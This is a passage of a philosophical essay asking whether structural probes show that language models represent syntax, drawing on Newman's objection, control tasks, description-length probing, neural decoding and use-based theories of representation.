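In probing, the researcher interprets each vector as denoting a word and each link in the spanning tree as denoting a link in the sentence. Suppose the probe places "cat" and "mouse" so close together that the spanning tree joins them, although they are not linked in the sentence. The researcher can validly infer that the nouns are linked, but the inference is unsound. The UUAS is the proportion of valid inferences to a link that are sound. It measures how faithfully the activations represent the sentence for the researcher, given this interpretation.

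Contessa sets a very low bar for representation, so a probe's accuracy doesn't measure whether a network's activations represent syntax at all. In his example, someone uses Rutherford's model of the atom to represent a hockey puck sliding on ice, with the electron standing for the puck and the nucleus for the ice. The user could infer that the puck has a negative charge and orbits the ice. Every such conclusion may be false, but on his view the model still represents the puck on the ice, though quite unfaithfully. By the same standard, the activations of an untrained network, from which a probe recovers almost 60% of the links, are a partly faithful representation of syntax for anyone who interprets them that way.

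A more basic difficulty in using these accounts to settle what a network represents is that they deal with maps, models and diagrams, whose users already have minds. Callender and Cohen argue that models get their representational powers from those of mental states, which they leave to the philosophy of mind to explain. If an internal state could represent only when somebody interpreted it, the interpreter's own states would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. To stop this regress, an account of representation inside a brain or a network has to describe a use that isn't interpretation.

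One could also question whether surrogative reasoning always involves representation. Knuuttila, in *Surrogate Reasoning*, complains that philosophers have tended to conflate the two. If she is right, researchers could learn about syntax from activations as they might from any well-made instrument, yet the activations might not represent syntax, even for those researchers.

### What language models represent for the people who use them

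Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, applies this literature to language models. Distances between BERT's activations match distances in syntactic trees, and he takes this to suggest that BERT-type models, at least, represent the structure of the sentences they process. But he concludes that language models as a whole do not represent the structure of natural language.

Ruyant first considers the view that a model represents whatever its content resembles. On this view, a language model represents the structure of a language only if the language has a definite structure, the training texts are representative of it, the training process extracts it, and users exploit that structure in ordinary use. Ruyant has some doubts about the first two conditions, and thinks the results from probing make the third more plausible. He thinks the view fails on the fourth. Probing shows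 that people can, in principle, use a language model to make inferences about language. But most people use it to answer questions or draft emails, and they rely on a mixture of grammar, facts, anecdotes and the habits of a helpful assistant.

Ruyant prefers a view on which norms of appropriate use, rather than users' intentions, settle what a model represents. A user who postulates that a language model resembles the structure of English would have to specify in what respect, and the model's billions of parameters are too opaque for that. Intentions also make it hard to explain misuse. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is using the wrong map, even if they intend it to represent Brussels. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, where its makers largely decide what counts as appropriate.

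Ruyant's argument may well be right about a chatbot and the person typing into it, but it has little bearing on the dispute over probes, because the user in the argument is always a person. Someone asking for a recipe can't exploit the distances between activations at layer 7, having no access to them, but the network could still depend on those distances at every word.

### The same inference in neuroscience

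Neuroscientists faced the problem earlier. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at tilted stripes while a scanner records activity across a region of the brain. The researcher then trains a classifier to tell from the recorded pattern which way the stripes were tilted. Researchers often treat success at decoding information from patterns of neural activity as strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the decoder's dictum and argues that it is false.

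Their reconstruction of the case for the dictum involves a second surrogate. Neuroscientists generally distrust powerful non-linear classifiers, which might extract information that the brain itself could not. They prefer linear ones on the grounds that one group of neurons can plausibly read another by something like a weighted sum. The linear classifier thus stands in for the brain's own read-out, and if the classifier can use the information, then supposedly the brain can too. Researchers who restrict themselves to simple probes often reason the same way about networks, with the probe standing in for the later layers.

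Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". A classifier uses any difference that helps it distinguish the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Their best evidence comes from vision, where other methods have already shown what many regions do. V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one experiment they cite, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two regions by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the more specialised for motion.

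Failure to decode information is no more reliable than success as evidence of what a system represents. In macaques, recordings from single cells show that certain regions strongly represent the identity of faces, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of those regions. Decoding can also succeed when the researcher has the wrong representational scheme in mind. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the binary codes of numbers could be decoded from features of their decimal form. This is possible because the two notations correspond systematically, even though they represent numbers differently.

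Some of these problems do not arise for language models. A brain scan blurs together the activity of many neurons, and Ritchie and colleagues suspect that some decoding depends on incidental features of how the signal reaches the scanner. A researcher can record a network's activations exactly. The case for linear read-out is also stronger, since transformer layers multiply activations by matrices. But a probe is still greedy, because it is trained only to predict the treebank, not to find the information that the network goes on to use.

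Ritchie and colleagues argue that it would help to connect the structure of the activity to behaviour. A simple correlation is too weak, because the information in a region can correlate with what the brain uses without being used itself. They want a psychologically plausible model of how later processing uses the pattern. In two studies they describe, people responded faster the further a brain pattern lay from the classifier's boundary between two categories, as a standard model of decision-making predicts. They consider such results a promising step but don't treat them as proof.

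### Later layers as the user

The best answer to the worry about users is that the network may contain its own user. In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, Bartels (2006) holds that a structural match makes something only a potential representation, and that a further mechanism determines its actual target. He allows this mechanism to be causal as well as intentional. The user could therefore be a later stage of processing that takes the activations as input, rather than a person with a purpose.

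Suppose BERT has to fill in a hidden verb in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". In a middle layer, after multiplication by B, the vector at the gap is closer to the vector for "keys" than to the one for "cabinet". A later layer uses the noun with the nearest vector to determine whether the verb should be plural, and the network produces "are". The later layer uses the distances roughly as the traveller uses the map: it responds to a relation in the vehicle in a way that suits the corresponding relation in the sentence. This explanation involves no researcher and would hold even if nobody had invented the structural probe.

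A transformer has parts that could work this way. An attention head, which moves information between words, multiplies activations by two learned matrices. It then takes the dot product of the resulting vectors for a pair of words, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The result helps determine how much one word's new vector draws on the other word. The probe's distance contains the same operation:

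‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ · Bhⱼ)

In the worked example, "cat" is at (1, 0, 0, 0) and "The" is at (1, 1, 0, 0). Their squared lengths are 1 and 2 and their dot product is 1, so the squared distance is 1 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 1. A head whose two matrices both resembled B would compute the dot product, which is the only part of the squared distance that depends on both words. Each squared length depends on only one word, and an earlier layer could in principle supply it. A network could therefore use the distances, but this is no evidence that any trained network does.

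A layer of a network doesn't seem to reason, to have beliefs about the sentence, or to be able to decide to disregard a misleading part of the map, as the knowledgeable traveller can. "Surrogative reasoning" therefore seems to fit a layer only in a thin sense. That sense may be enough to explain behaviour, and it avoids the regress that an inner interpreter would create. The greater danger is that it becomes too thin. Every layer depends on the activations it receives, so if any dependence counted as use, later layers would use everything that a probe could find. Even in the thin sense, surrogative reasoning requires later layers to respond to the distances themselves. Theories of exploitation are attempts to specify what that involves beyond mere dependence.

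The reply also depends on where in the network the match occurs. The structural probe did best at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layer 15 of 24 in BERT-large, so several later layers could have used the distances. After the last layer, BERT fills in a hidden word using only the vector at that position. The distances between words at that layer therefore can't affect the choice, even if a probe can recover the tree from them.

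## Why is a match of structure not enough?

In one sense, any set of vectors matches any syntax tree, provided there are as many vectors as words. Finding a match of that kind between a network's activations and a tree would therefore be no discovery. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions.

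### Newman's objection

Newman (1928) argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only the world's structure would amount to knowing almost nothing. If we say only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we have said only that the world contains the right number of objects. Logicians define a relation as just a list of which objects go together, and a suitable list always exists if the number of objects is right.

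We can label a network's five activations for "The cat chases the mouse" v₁ to v₅, in word order, and define a relation S that holds only between v₁ and v₂, v₂ and v₃, v₃ and v₅, and v₄ and v₅. Two vectors stand in S exactly when the sentence's tree links their words, so the vectors have the tree's structure under S. This would be true whatever numbers the vectors contained, and we could match five pebbles to the tree in the same way. We could also match the vectors to a different tree. If the tree linked every other word to the first "The", we would define a relation that pairs v₁ with each of the other four vectors. There are 125 ways to join five words into a tree, and the same vectors match every one of them under some relation.

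Newman required relations to carry over in both directions. Swoyer's notion of a structure-preserving map is easier to satisfy, so it is also open to Newman's objection.

Newman showed that the problem remains even if we exclude "fictitious" relations, those that, arguably like S, are only lists. Suppose four objects have the names a, α, β and γ, and the desired structure links a to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has that structure, and it is more than a list. Russell's defender would have to call this relation trivial and insist on an important one. But if all we know about the relations is which objects they join, we can't tell which are important. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow some direct knowledge of a particular relation. Readers usually take Russell's reply, in a letter that April, as a concession, although *Well-Ordering in the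 Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

Researchers who study networks are in a better position than Russell because they can inspect the activations and say which relation they mean. "Is at a squared distance of about 1 after multiplication by B" is a definite relation that applies to any sentence. But anyone who claims only that some matrix B produces distances matching those in the trees still faces Newman's objection, because training uses the trees to find B.

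Even a match under a definite relation isn't enough for representation, because matching is symmetric and representation is not. Newman's example of shared structure is a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between people who know each other. The people have the same structure as the map, but they don't represent it. Likewise, if BERT's activations match the trees in the Penn Treebank, then the trees match the activations. But linguists annotated those trees in the early 1990s, before BERT existed, and the trees don't represent its activations.

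In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies the general worry to language models. He argues that structural matches are so common that an account of representation based on them alone would count any structure as a representation. Researchers who find a match inside a network have to rule out coincidence, among other things.

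### Fitting a probe to nonsense

A structural probe can produce such a coincidence by itself, since some matrix nearly always fits the activations of a single short sentence to a wrong tree. The five activations only have to be affinely independent, which means that if we subtract the activation for "The" from the other four, none of the resulting difference vectors is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix can then send these four vectors to any positions we choose. For the wrong tree in which every other word is linked to "The", we can choose (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), with "The" at the origin. Each of the four words is then at a squared distance of 1 from "The" and 2 from the other three, as in the wrong tree. The theorem in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* gives positions for any other tree.

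The same method works for several sentences at once. A 20-word sentence has 19 difference vectors. The activations of BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, so a single matrix can send up to 1,024 linearly independent vectors to any targets we choose. Fifty-three 20-word sentences have 53 × 19 = 1,007 difference vectors. If these are linearly independent, one matrix B can give all 10,070 distances in the 53 sentences exactly the right values, even if the trees are random. Because the probe never compares words from different sentences, all the trees can occupy the same space, so Bh needs only 19 dimensions. The limit may be higher than 53, because rotating a sentence's positions leaves its distances unchanged, which gives the fit some extra freedom.

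A perfect score on those 53 sentences would therefore not be evidence about the network. Vectors of random numbers would score just as well. But the training part of the Penn Treebank has 39,832 sentences, about 750 times as many, and we wouldn't expect a matrix fitted to random trees to give the right tree for a new sentence. So the evidence is the score on held-out sentences. Newman's lists can't produce such a score, since a list of pairs for one sentence can't be used to predict the pairs in the next.

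### Control tasks

Success on unseen sentences makes coincidence very unlikely, but the probe may still have learned much of the syntax itself instead of reading it from the network. Most words in the new sentences also appear in the probe's training data, so the probe might have memorised how each word usually behaves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way by giving them a meaningless task.

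Hewitt and Liang built control tasks with made-up labels. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The network can't have learned these tags and rules from its training text, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. But each word keeps the same tag or rule in every sentence, so a probe that can identify a word from its activation can memorise the word's tag or rule and apply it in new sentences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

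These are some of their results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a matrix. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network, here with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
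| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Finding the head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the head, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The MLP found random "heads" slightly more often than real ones. Even the bilinear probe learned the meaningless rules well enough to get 82% of words right in unseen sentences. Hewitt and Liang could often make probes more selective with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Reducing the part-of-speech MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task and by 12.2 points on the control task.

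Control tasks also change the comparison with untrained networks. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo, so training made little difference to accuracy. But selectivity was higher for the trained layer, at 31.4 against 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words. For finding heads, the trained layer scored higher on both measures, and a bilinear probe was 84.5% accurate on it, against 79.9% on the untrained network.

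The selectivity control covers only one shortcut, memorising words. It doesn't cover word order, and a chain that joins each word to the next already recovers nearly half the links in the Penn Treebank. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey that still recommends the method, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer, and they could succeed by detecting how far along the reasoning the state comes from. One control therefore assigns random labels to positions, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

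Other researchers compare activations with vectors that ignore context. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* takes a high score on context-free vectors to mean that the probe itself has become a parser. Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe whose output for a word barely changes from sentence to sentence, which isolates what the word itself contributes. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, report that context-free vectors are sometimes competitive with BERT on a set of syntactic tasks that includes the structural probe but also easier tasks, such as finding the root.

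*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task always comes from the probe alone. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and this probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. Its selectivity would make it the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective.

### Counting the effort

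In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, selectivity depended greatly on the probe's size, which the experimenters had to choose. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count a probe's complexity as part of its score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can recover the labels.

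She can use a probe to compress them. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, that label costs one bit, and if it gives 1/8, the label costs three. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the total is

bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label for the word with activation hᵢ. A large probe that memorises every word makes the labels cheap but is itself expensive to send. Voita and Titov call the version with an explicit cost for the probe's weights the variational code. In their online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small block of labels, she and Bob train identical probes on it, and she uses the result to compress the next, larger block. This rewards regularities that a probe can pick up from few examples.

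They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before any context comes in.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

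At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take 64% more bits to encode with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer. The probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had a shorter description length in all ten.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. Given two linked words, a probe on ELMo's first layer identified the type of link correctly 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 74 kilobits long for the trained network and 106 for the random one. But on a different task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random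 network at layer 2.

Measuring description length doesn't entirely remove the choice of probe. Alice and Bob must agree in advance on a type of probe, and on either a way of counting the bits needed to describe its weights or a way of training it. A regularity that takes few bits to describe with one type of probe can take many with another, so the result still depends on what the researcher counts as simple.

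### The information was there all along

Information theory also supplies an argument that looks fatal to probing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the purpose of a probe to be measuring how much information activations R carry about a linguistic property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations.

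BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they can't contain information about syntax that the sentence lacks. They could contain less, but only if different sentences produced the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues assume this never happens, which is reasonable for vectors of several hundred finely graded numbers. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same argument applies to an untrained network, provided it also produces different activations for different sentences.

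On this view, Hewitt and Liang draw a false contrast between a probe that has found structure and one that has merely learned the task. The best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because it gives the closest estimate of the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising probes for memorising, because speakers have to memorise words too and because the control tasks remove the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

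Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the limits of this view. They trained large probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared the results with those for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In six languages, they estimated that BERT's activations contained less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, although in theory they contain at least as much. They attribute this to the probes having too little training data to extract the information that was there.

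For types of dependency link, BERT was ahead of fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In English, the total is 4.48 bits per link. FastText leaves 1.00 bit of that and BERT leaves 0.45, less than half as much.

The theorem is sound, given its assumption, but it shows that total information is the wrong quantity for judging what a network has learned. A sentence in cipher contains all the syntax of the original, but only someone with the key can recover it. BERT might make a sentence's syntax more accessible. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as an alternative reading of probing results, and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

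### Why a linear probe?

Most researchers have dealt with accessibility by restricting probes to linear maps. One reason is that a linear probe can compute little itself, so its success presumably depends more on the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP probe often tagged "Systems", in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name, perhaps because the probe itself had combined information about plurals and names. Their linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes make fewer errors overall.

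Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a more principled argument. They prove that if two networks always give the same output scores, then under standard conditions the networks' final-layer activations can differ only by an affine change of coordinates, which may rotate, stretch, skew or shift the space. A good family of probes shouldn't detect a property in one network and miss it in the other just because the coordinates differ. If we also limit the family's number of adjustable weights, in a precise mathematical sense, the family must consist of all polynomials up to some degree.

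Linear probes meet the condition because they are polynomials of degree one, but polynomials of degree two meet it too. The structural probe is of degree two. Its matrix is a linear map, but the squared distance it computes multiplies activations by one another. Allowing such products can make a large difference. On a test of agreement between words, a probe that multiplies two weighted sums beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one. This may be because agreement depends on both words together, since two singulars agree and so do two plurals. The argument therefore gives a principled reason to allow linear probes, but not to prefer them to quadratic ones. The proof also concerns the final layer, whereas structural probes do best in the middle of the network.

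A linear probe's failure is also not good evidence that a structure is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear version of the structural probe that recovers trees more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that the structural probe and its linear successors are all based on the assumption that linguistic structure is linearly readable.

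A linear probe can also succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity from a large enough set of random non-linear features. In the paper's simulation, a width of about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network. In the reverse test, the two quantities explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations, compared with 99% for a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

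Kutluozen and colleagues study vision models, and their reverse test wouldn't settle the question for syntax, because syntax might explain little of the variation in a network's activations and still affect the output. But their result undermines the idea that if a probe is simple, the network must have computed the structure the probe finds. Using only linear probes seems useful and partly justified, but it doesn't seem to separate structure already in the network from structure the probe computes.

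### Maps that the network could compute

Perhaps the network's architecture, rather than the researcher, should determine which maps are allowed. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the form of the component that reads the activations. Its probe for syntax has the form of an attention head, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Like any attention head, the probe has two matrices, K for one word in a pair and Q for the other. Training adjusts them so that the resulting dot products identify each word's syntactic head in the tree.

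An English sentence in the treebank carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far fewer from an untrained network. Forcing K and Q to be equal, which makes the probe resemble a structural probe, lowered the best English result to 23 bits. Researchers had adopted this restriction for simplicity, but it apparently excluded some of the information a head could extract.

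This is a better answer than linearity because it ties accessibility to a particular component that reads the activations, but "could compute" still allows too much. BERT-base's activations have 768 dimensions, so the activations for 38 sentences of 20 words (38 × 20 = 760) can all be linearly independent. Suppose they are. Some key matrix K can then send the words of every sentence to 20 directions at right angles, and some query matrix Q can give the dot products any values we like. This fits within the 64 dimensions that each of BERT-base's heads uses, and it works even if the trees are random. Requiring that a head could compute the trees therefore doesn't rule out random ones, and the evidence still has to come from success on unseen sentences. Allowing everything that several later layers could compute with freely chosen weights would rule out even less. Interventions on activations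 face a parallel problem, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a proof that almost any network implements any algorithm if the translation between them can be chosen freely enough.

Restricting the maps to those that the later layers actually compute, with their existing weights, would answer Newman's objection. The relation would then be definite before anyone consulted a treebank, and a match with the trees might not exist. Pimentel and colleagues also tried this, by feeding the weights from BERT's own attention heads into their procedure for scoring trees. No single head produced weights that strongly resembled the trees. The researchers note that the heads might each use part of the syntactic information, and leave open whether BERT uses that information at all.

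## When does a match of structure count as a representation for the network?

Activations could match a sentence's tree under a definite relation without the match affecting what the network does. Most philosophers who explain representation by shared structure therefore require that the system use the match, though they disagree about what that use has to determine.

Robert Cummins argues in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) that function settles only what a representation is aimed at. On his view, a structure represents everything that shares it, so a rough map that fits two towns represents both. The mechanism that uses the map has a target, which depends on the mechanism's function, and an error occurs when the map doesn't fit that target. On this view, a network would misrepresent a sentence if its function at some point were to represent the sentence's tree but its activations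 matched a different tree. This defines error clearly, but researchers still have to establish the function by other means.

For Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, representation requires use. Their *Notes toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004) starts from second-order resemblance, a match between relations in the vehicle and relations in its target. They add that the system must interpret the vehicle. By this they mean that the resemblance shapes how the system is disposed to behave towards the target, not that the system contains an inner reader.

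In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state has to do to count as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, explains this "job description challenge" with the example of a kidney. If a physiologist claimed that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would ask how, and the answer would be about tubules and hormones. That might be a good explanation, but the word "representation" would add nothing to it. A theory that posits representations in a brain or a network therefore has to show, in mechanical terms, that certain states are about something, that they can be wrong, and that what they are about affects what they cause. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* (2017) points out that if a state's content doesn't affect what the state causes, mentioning that content in an explanation is redundant.

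Ramsey thinks internal models meet the challenge. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, steering the car along an S-shaped road. He thinks detectors, which are states that respond reliably to one kind of thing, do not meet the challenge. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns the water on when a hand appears, much as a handle does when somebody turns it, and we can understand both without saying they represent anything.

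Ramsey believed that theories based on neural networks mostly posit detectors, not representations, even when the detectors are called representations. Morgan disagrees, partly because the distances between groups of activations in trained networks mirror relations among the things the networks classify. The structural probe's results are similar, and they would help to answer Ramsey if a language model used the distances the probe finds roughly as the toy car uses its groove.

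### A rat planning a route

The standard example of a structural match that is used is the rat's internal map of a maze. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and this pattern of co-activation matches the layout of the maze. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021) notes, in discussing Nicholas Shea's work, that the cells themselves are not arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the maze.

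Several models of route planning explain how a rat could use this pattern while standing still. In a simplified case, a nest N and some food F are joined by a short route through P and a longer one through Q and then R. Activity starts at the cell for F and spreads, one step at a time, to every cell with a strong connection to an active one. After one step it reaches the cells for P and R. It reaches the cell for N after two steps by way of P, whereas the route through R and Q would take three, so the rat sets off towards P. The rat has used connections between cells in place of paths between places, and it finds the shorter route because the connections match the paths.

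Shea contrasts such a map with a family of states that is merely organised, in a reply to critics of his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*. In the map, a strong connection between two cells means that two places are close together. In a merely organised family, a neuron's firing might rise steadily with the quantity it represents, and later processes might respond accordingly, but no relation between two states itself represents anything.

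The contrast also separates Hewitt and Manning's two probes. If later layers read a word's depth in the tree from the length of its vector, each vector would carry the value for its own word, and the vectors would be an organised family. The distance between two vectors would represent a link between two words only if later layers responded to that distance.

### Changing the route and changing the success

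In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn the idea of use into a causal test. They borrow James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y. Here X is how closely the vehicle's structure matches the target's, and Y is how well the system performs. They imagine distorting the co-activation of a rat's place cells in a maze the rat already knows. If the rat uses the match, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

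One might object that the map alone does the causing. The experimenter changes only the rat's brain, so why bring in a relation between brain and maze? Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what the rat does with how well it does. The simplified maze shows the difference:

| Connection between the cells for P and F | Passage from P to F | Rat heads for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Open | P | Short route |
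| Weak | Open | Q | Needlessly long route |
| Strong | Blocked | P | Dead end |
| Weak | Blocked | Q | Best route available |

The connection alone determines where the rat heads, but whether that is a good choice also depends on the maze, since a strong connection leads to the best result in one maze and the worst in another. The rat does as well as it can exactly when the connection matches the passage, so predicting its success requires knowing whether the two match.

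A closer match need not always bring more success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a map showing every detail of the terrain would be too cumbersome to use, and that a model fitted too closely to past data predicts badly. So a network could be using an approximate tree even if a perfect one would not improve its performance further.

Yetman thinks that requiring success for representation is too strict. Someone who always aligns a map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. This seems right about a single user, but it is less of a problem for theories on which the relevant success is the kind that explains why the system has the map, since reading maps backwards would hardly explain why anyone kept them. Training would also tend to correct a network that consistently used the distances backwards. The example is still a reason to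 be cautious about negative results, because a network could represent a tree correctly but use it poorly.

### Sensitivity to relations

Williams, drawing on Shea, sets two conditions for a system to use a structural match, and applies them to language models. The first is causal sensitivity, which means later processing responds to the internal relations that make up the match. The second is success relevance, which means the system does better at its task the more closely those relations match the target.

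Shea gives an example of a match that fails the first condition. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match some relation among things in the environment. A researcher could read that relation off the colours, but the colours don't represent it, because no process in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as input. Similarly, a researcher can measure the distances that a structural probe finds, but the network might not use them.

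An activation's effect on the output doesn't show that the network uses relations between activations. Williams observes that Meng and colleagues, in a 2022 study of how language models store facts, traced the effects of particular activations but not of relations between them. Harding's criterion of use likewise concerns the information that activations carry, not the relations between them. If a researcher alters the vector for "keys" and the network switches from "are" to "is", it could have switched either because the vector is now at a different distance from the verb or because the vector no longer marks the noun as plural.

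The closest evidence Williams finds comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models prompts that named France's capital as an example and then asked for Poland's. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the activation they were processing, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added this vector to activations from other prompts, which changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention often raised the right city's rank without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

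Williams suggests, as a speculation, that a model might work out the vector from the example in the prompt:

v(Warsaw) ≈ v(Poland) + (v(Paris) − v(France))

A model that did this would be sensitive to a relation, because its answer would depend on the difference between two activations. Moving "Paris" and "France" by the same amount would leave the answer unchanged, while moving only one of them could change it. But the experiment added a ready-made vector to a single activation. If that vector worked as a general instruction to name the capital, the model could respond to it without comparing anything. The study therefore shows that the added vector affects the answer, but not whether the model computes it from a relation. Williams says only that the study hints at the sort of evidence needed.

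He also warns that sensitivity to one relation doesn't imply sensitivity to another. Even a model that computed differences in this way might ignore distances. For the structural probe, the relation is the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², and a researcher would have to show that later layers respond to that quantity or to a functionally equivalent one.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider theories of representation one at a time and reach a more confident conclusion about language models. As evidence of causal power, they cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. As evidence of shared structure, they cite experiments on colours and directions. After seeing examples of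 only northerly and easterly positions in a grid, GPT-3 could also name southerly and westerly ones.

These results may satisfy each theory separately. Williams's conditions are harder to meet, because the same relations that match the target must also affect the processing. The edits to Othello-GPT don't show that the relations between colour terms affect processing in another model, and the grid experiment tested GPT-3's answers without examining its activations.

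### What a language model is supposed to do

Causal sensitivity isn't enough for representation, because it concerns only what happens inside the network. Williams gives the example of a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns of activity, the asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog catches flies. To rule out such targets, we need to know what task the system performs and what counts as doing it well.

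Following Shea, Williams judges a system's success by the history that made it behave as it does. Natural selection, learning from feedback and an organism's own survival can all stabilise a behaviour because of its results, and those results set the standard of success. Frogs' habit of snapping at small dark moving things lasted because such things were usually food, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed.

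For a language model, the corresponding history is its training, which begins with next-word prediction. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it for a while. A model trained only on next-word prediction still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that remains the most likely next word. Many chatbots also get further training based partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truth, a chatbot trained this way fails when it answers "Warsaw".

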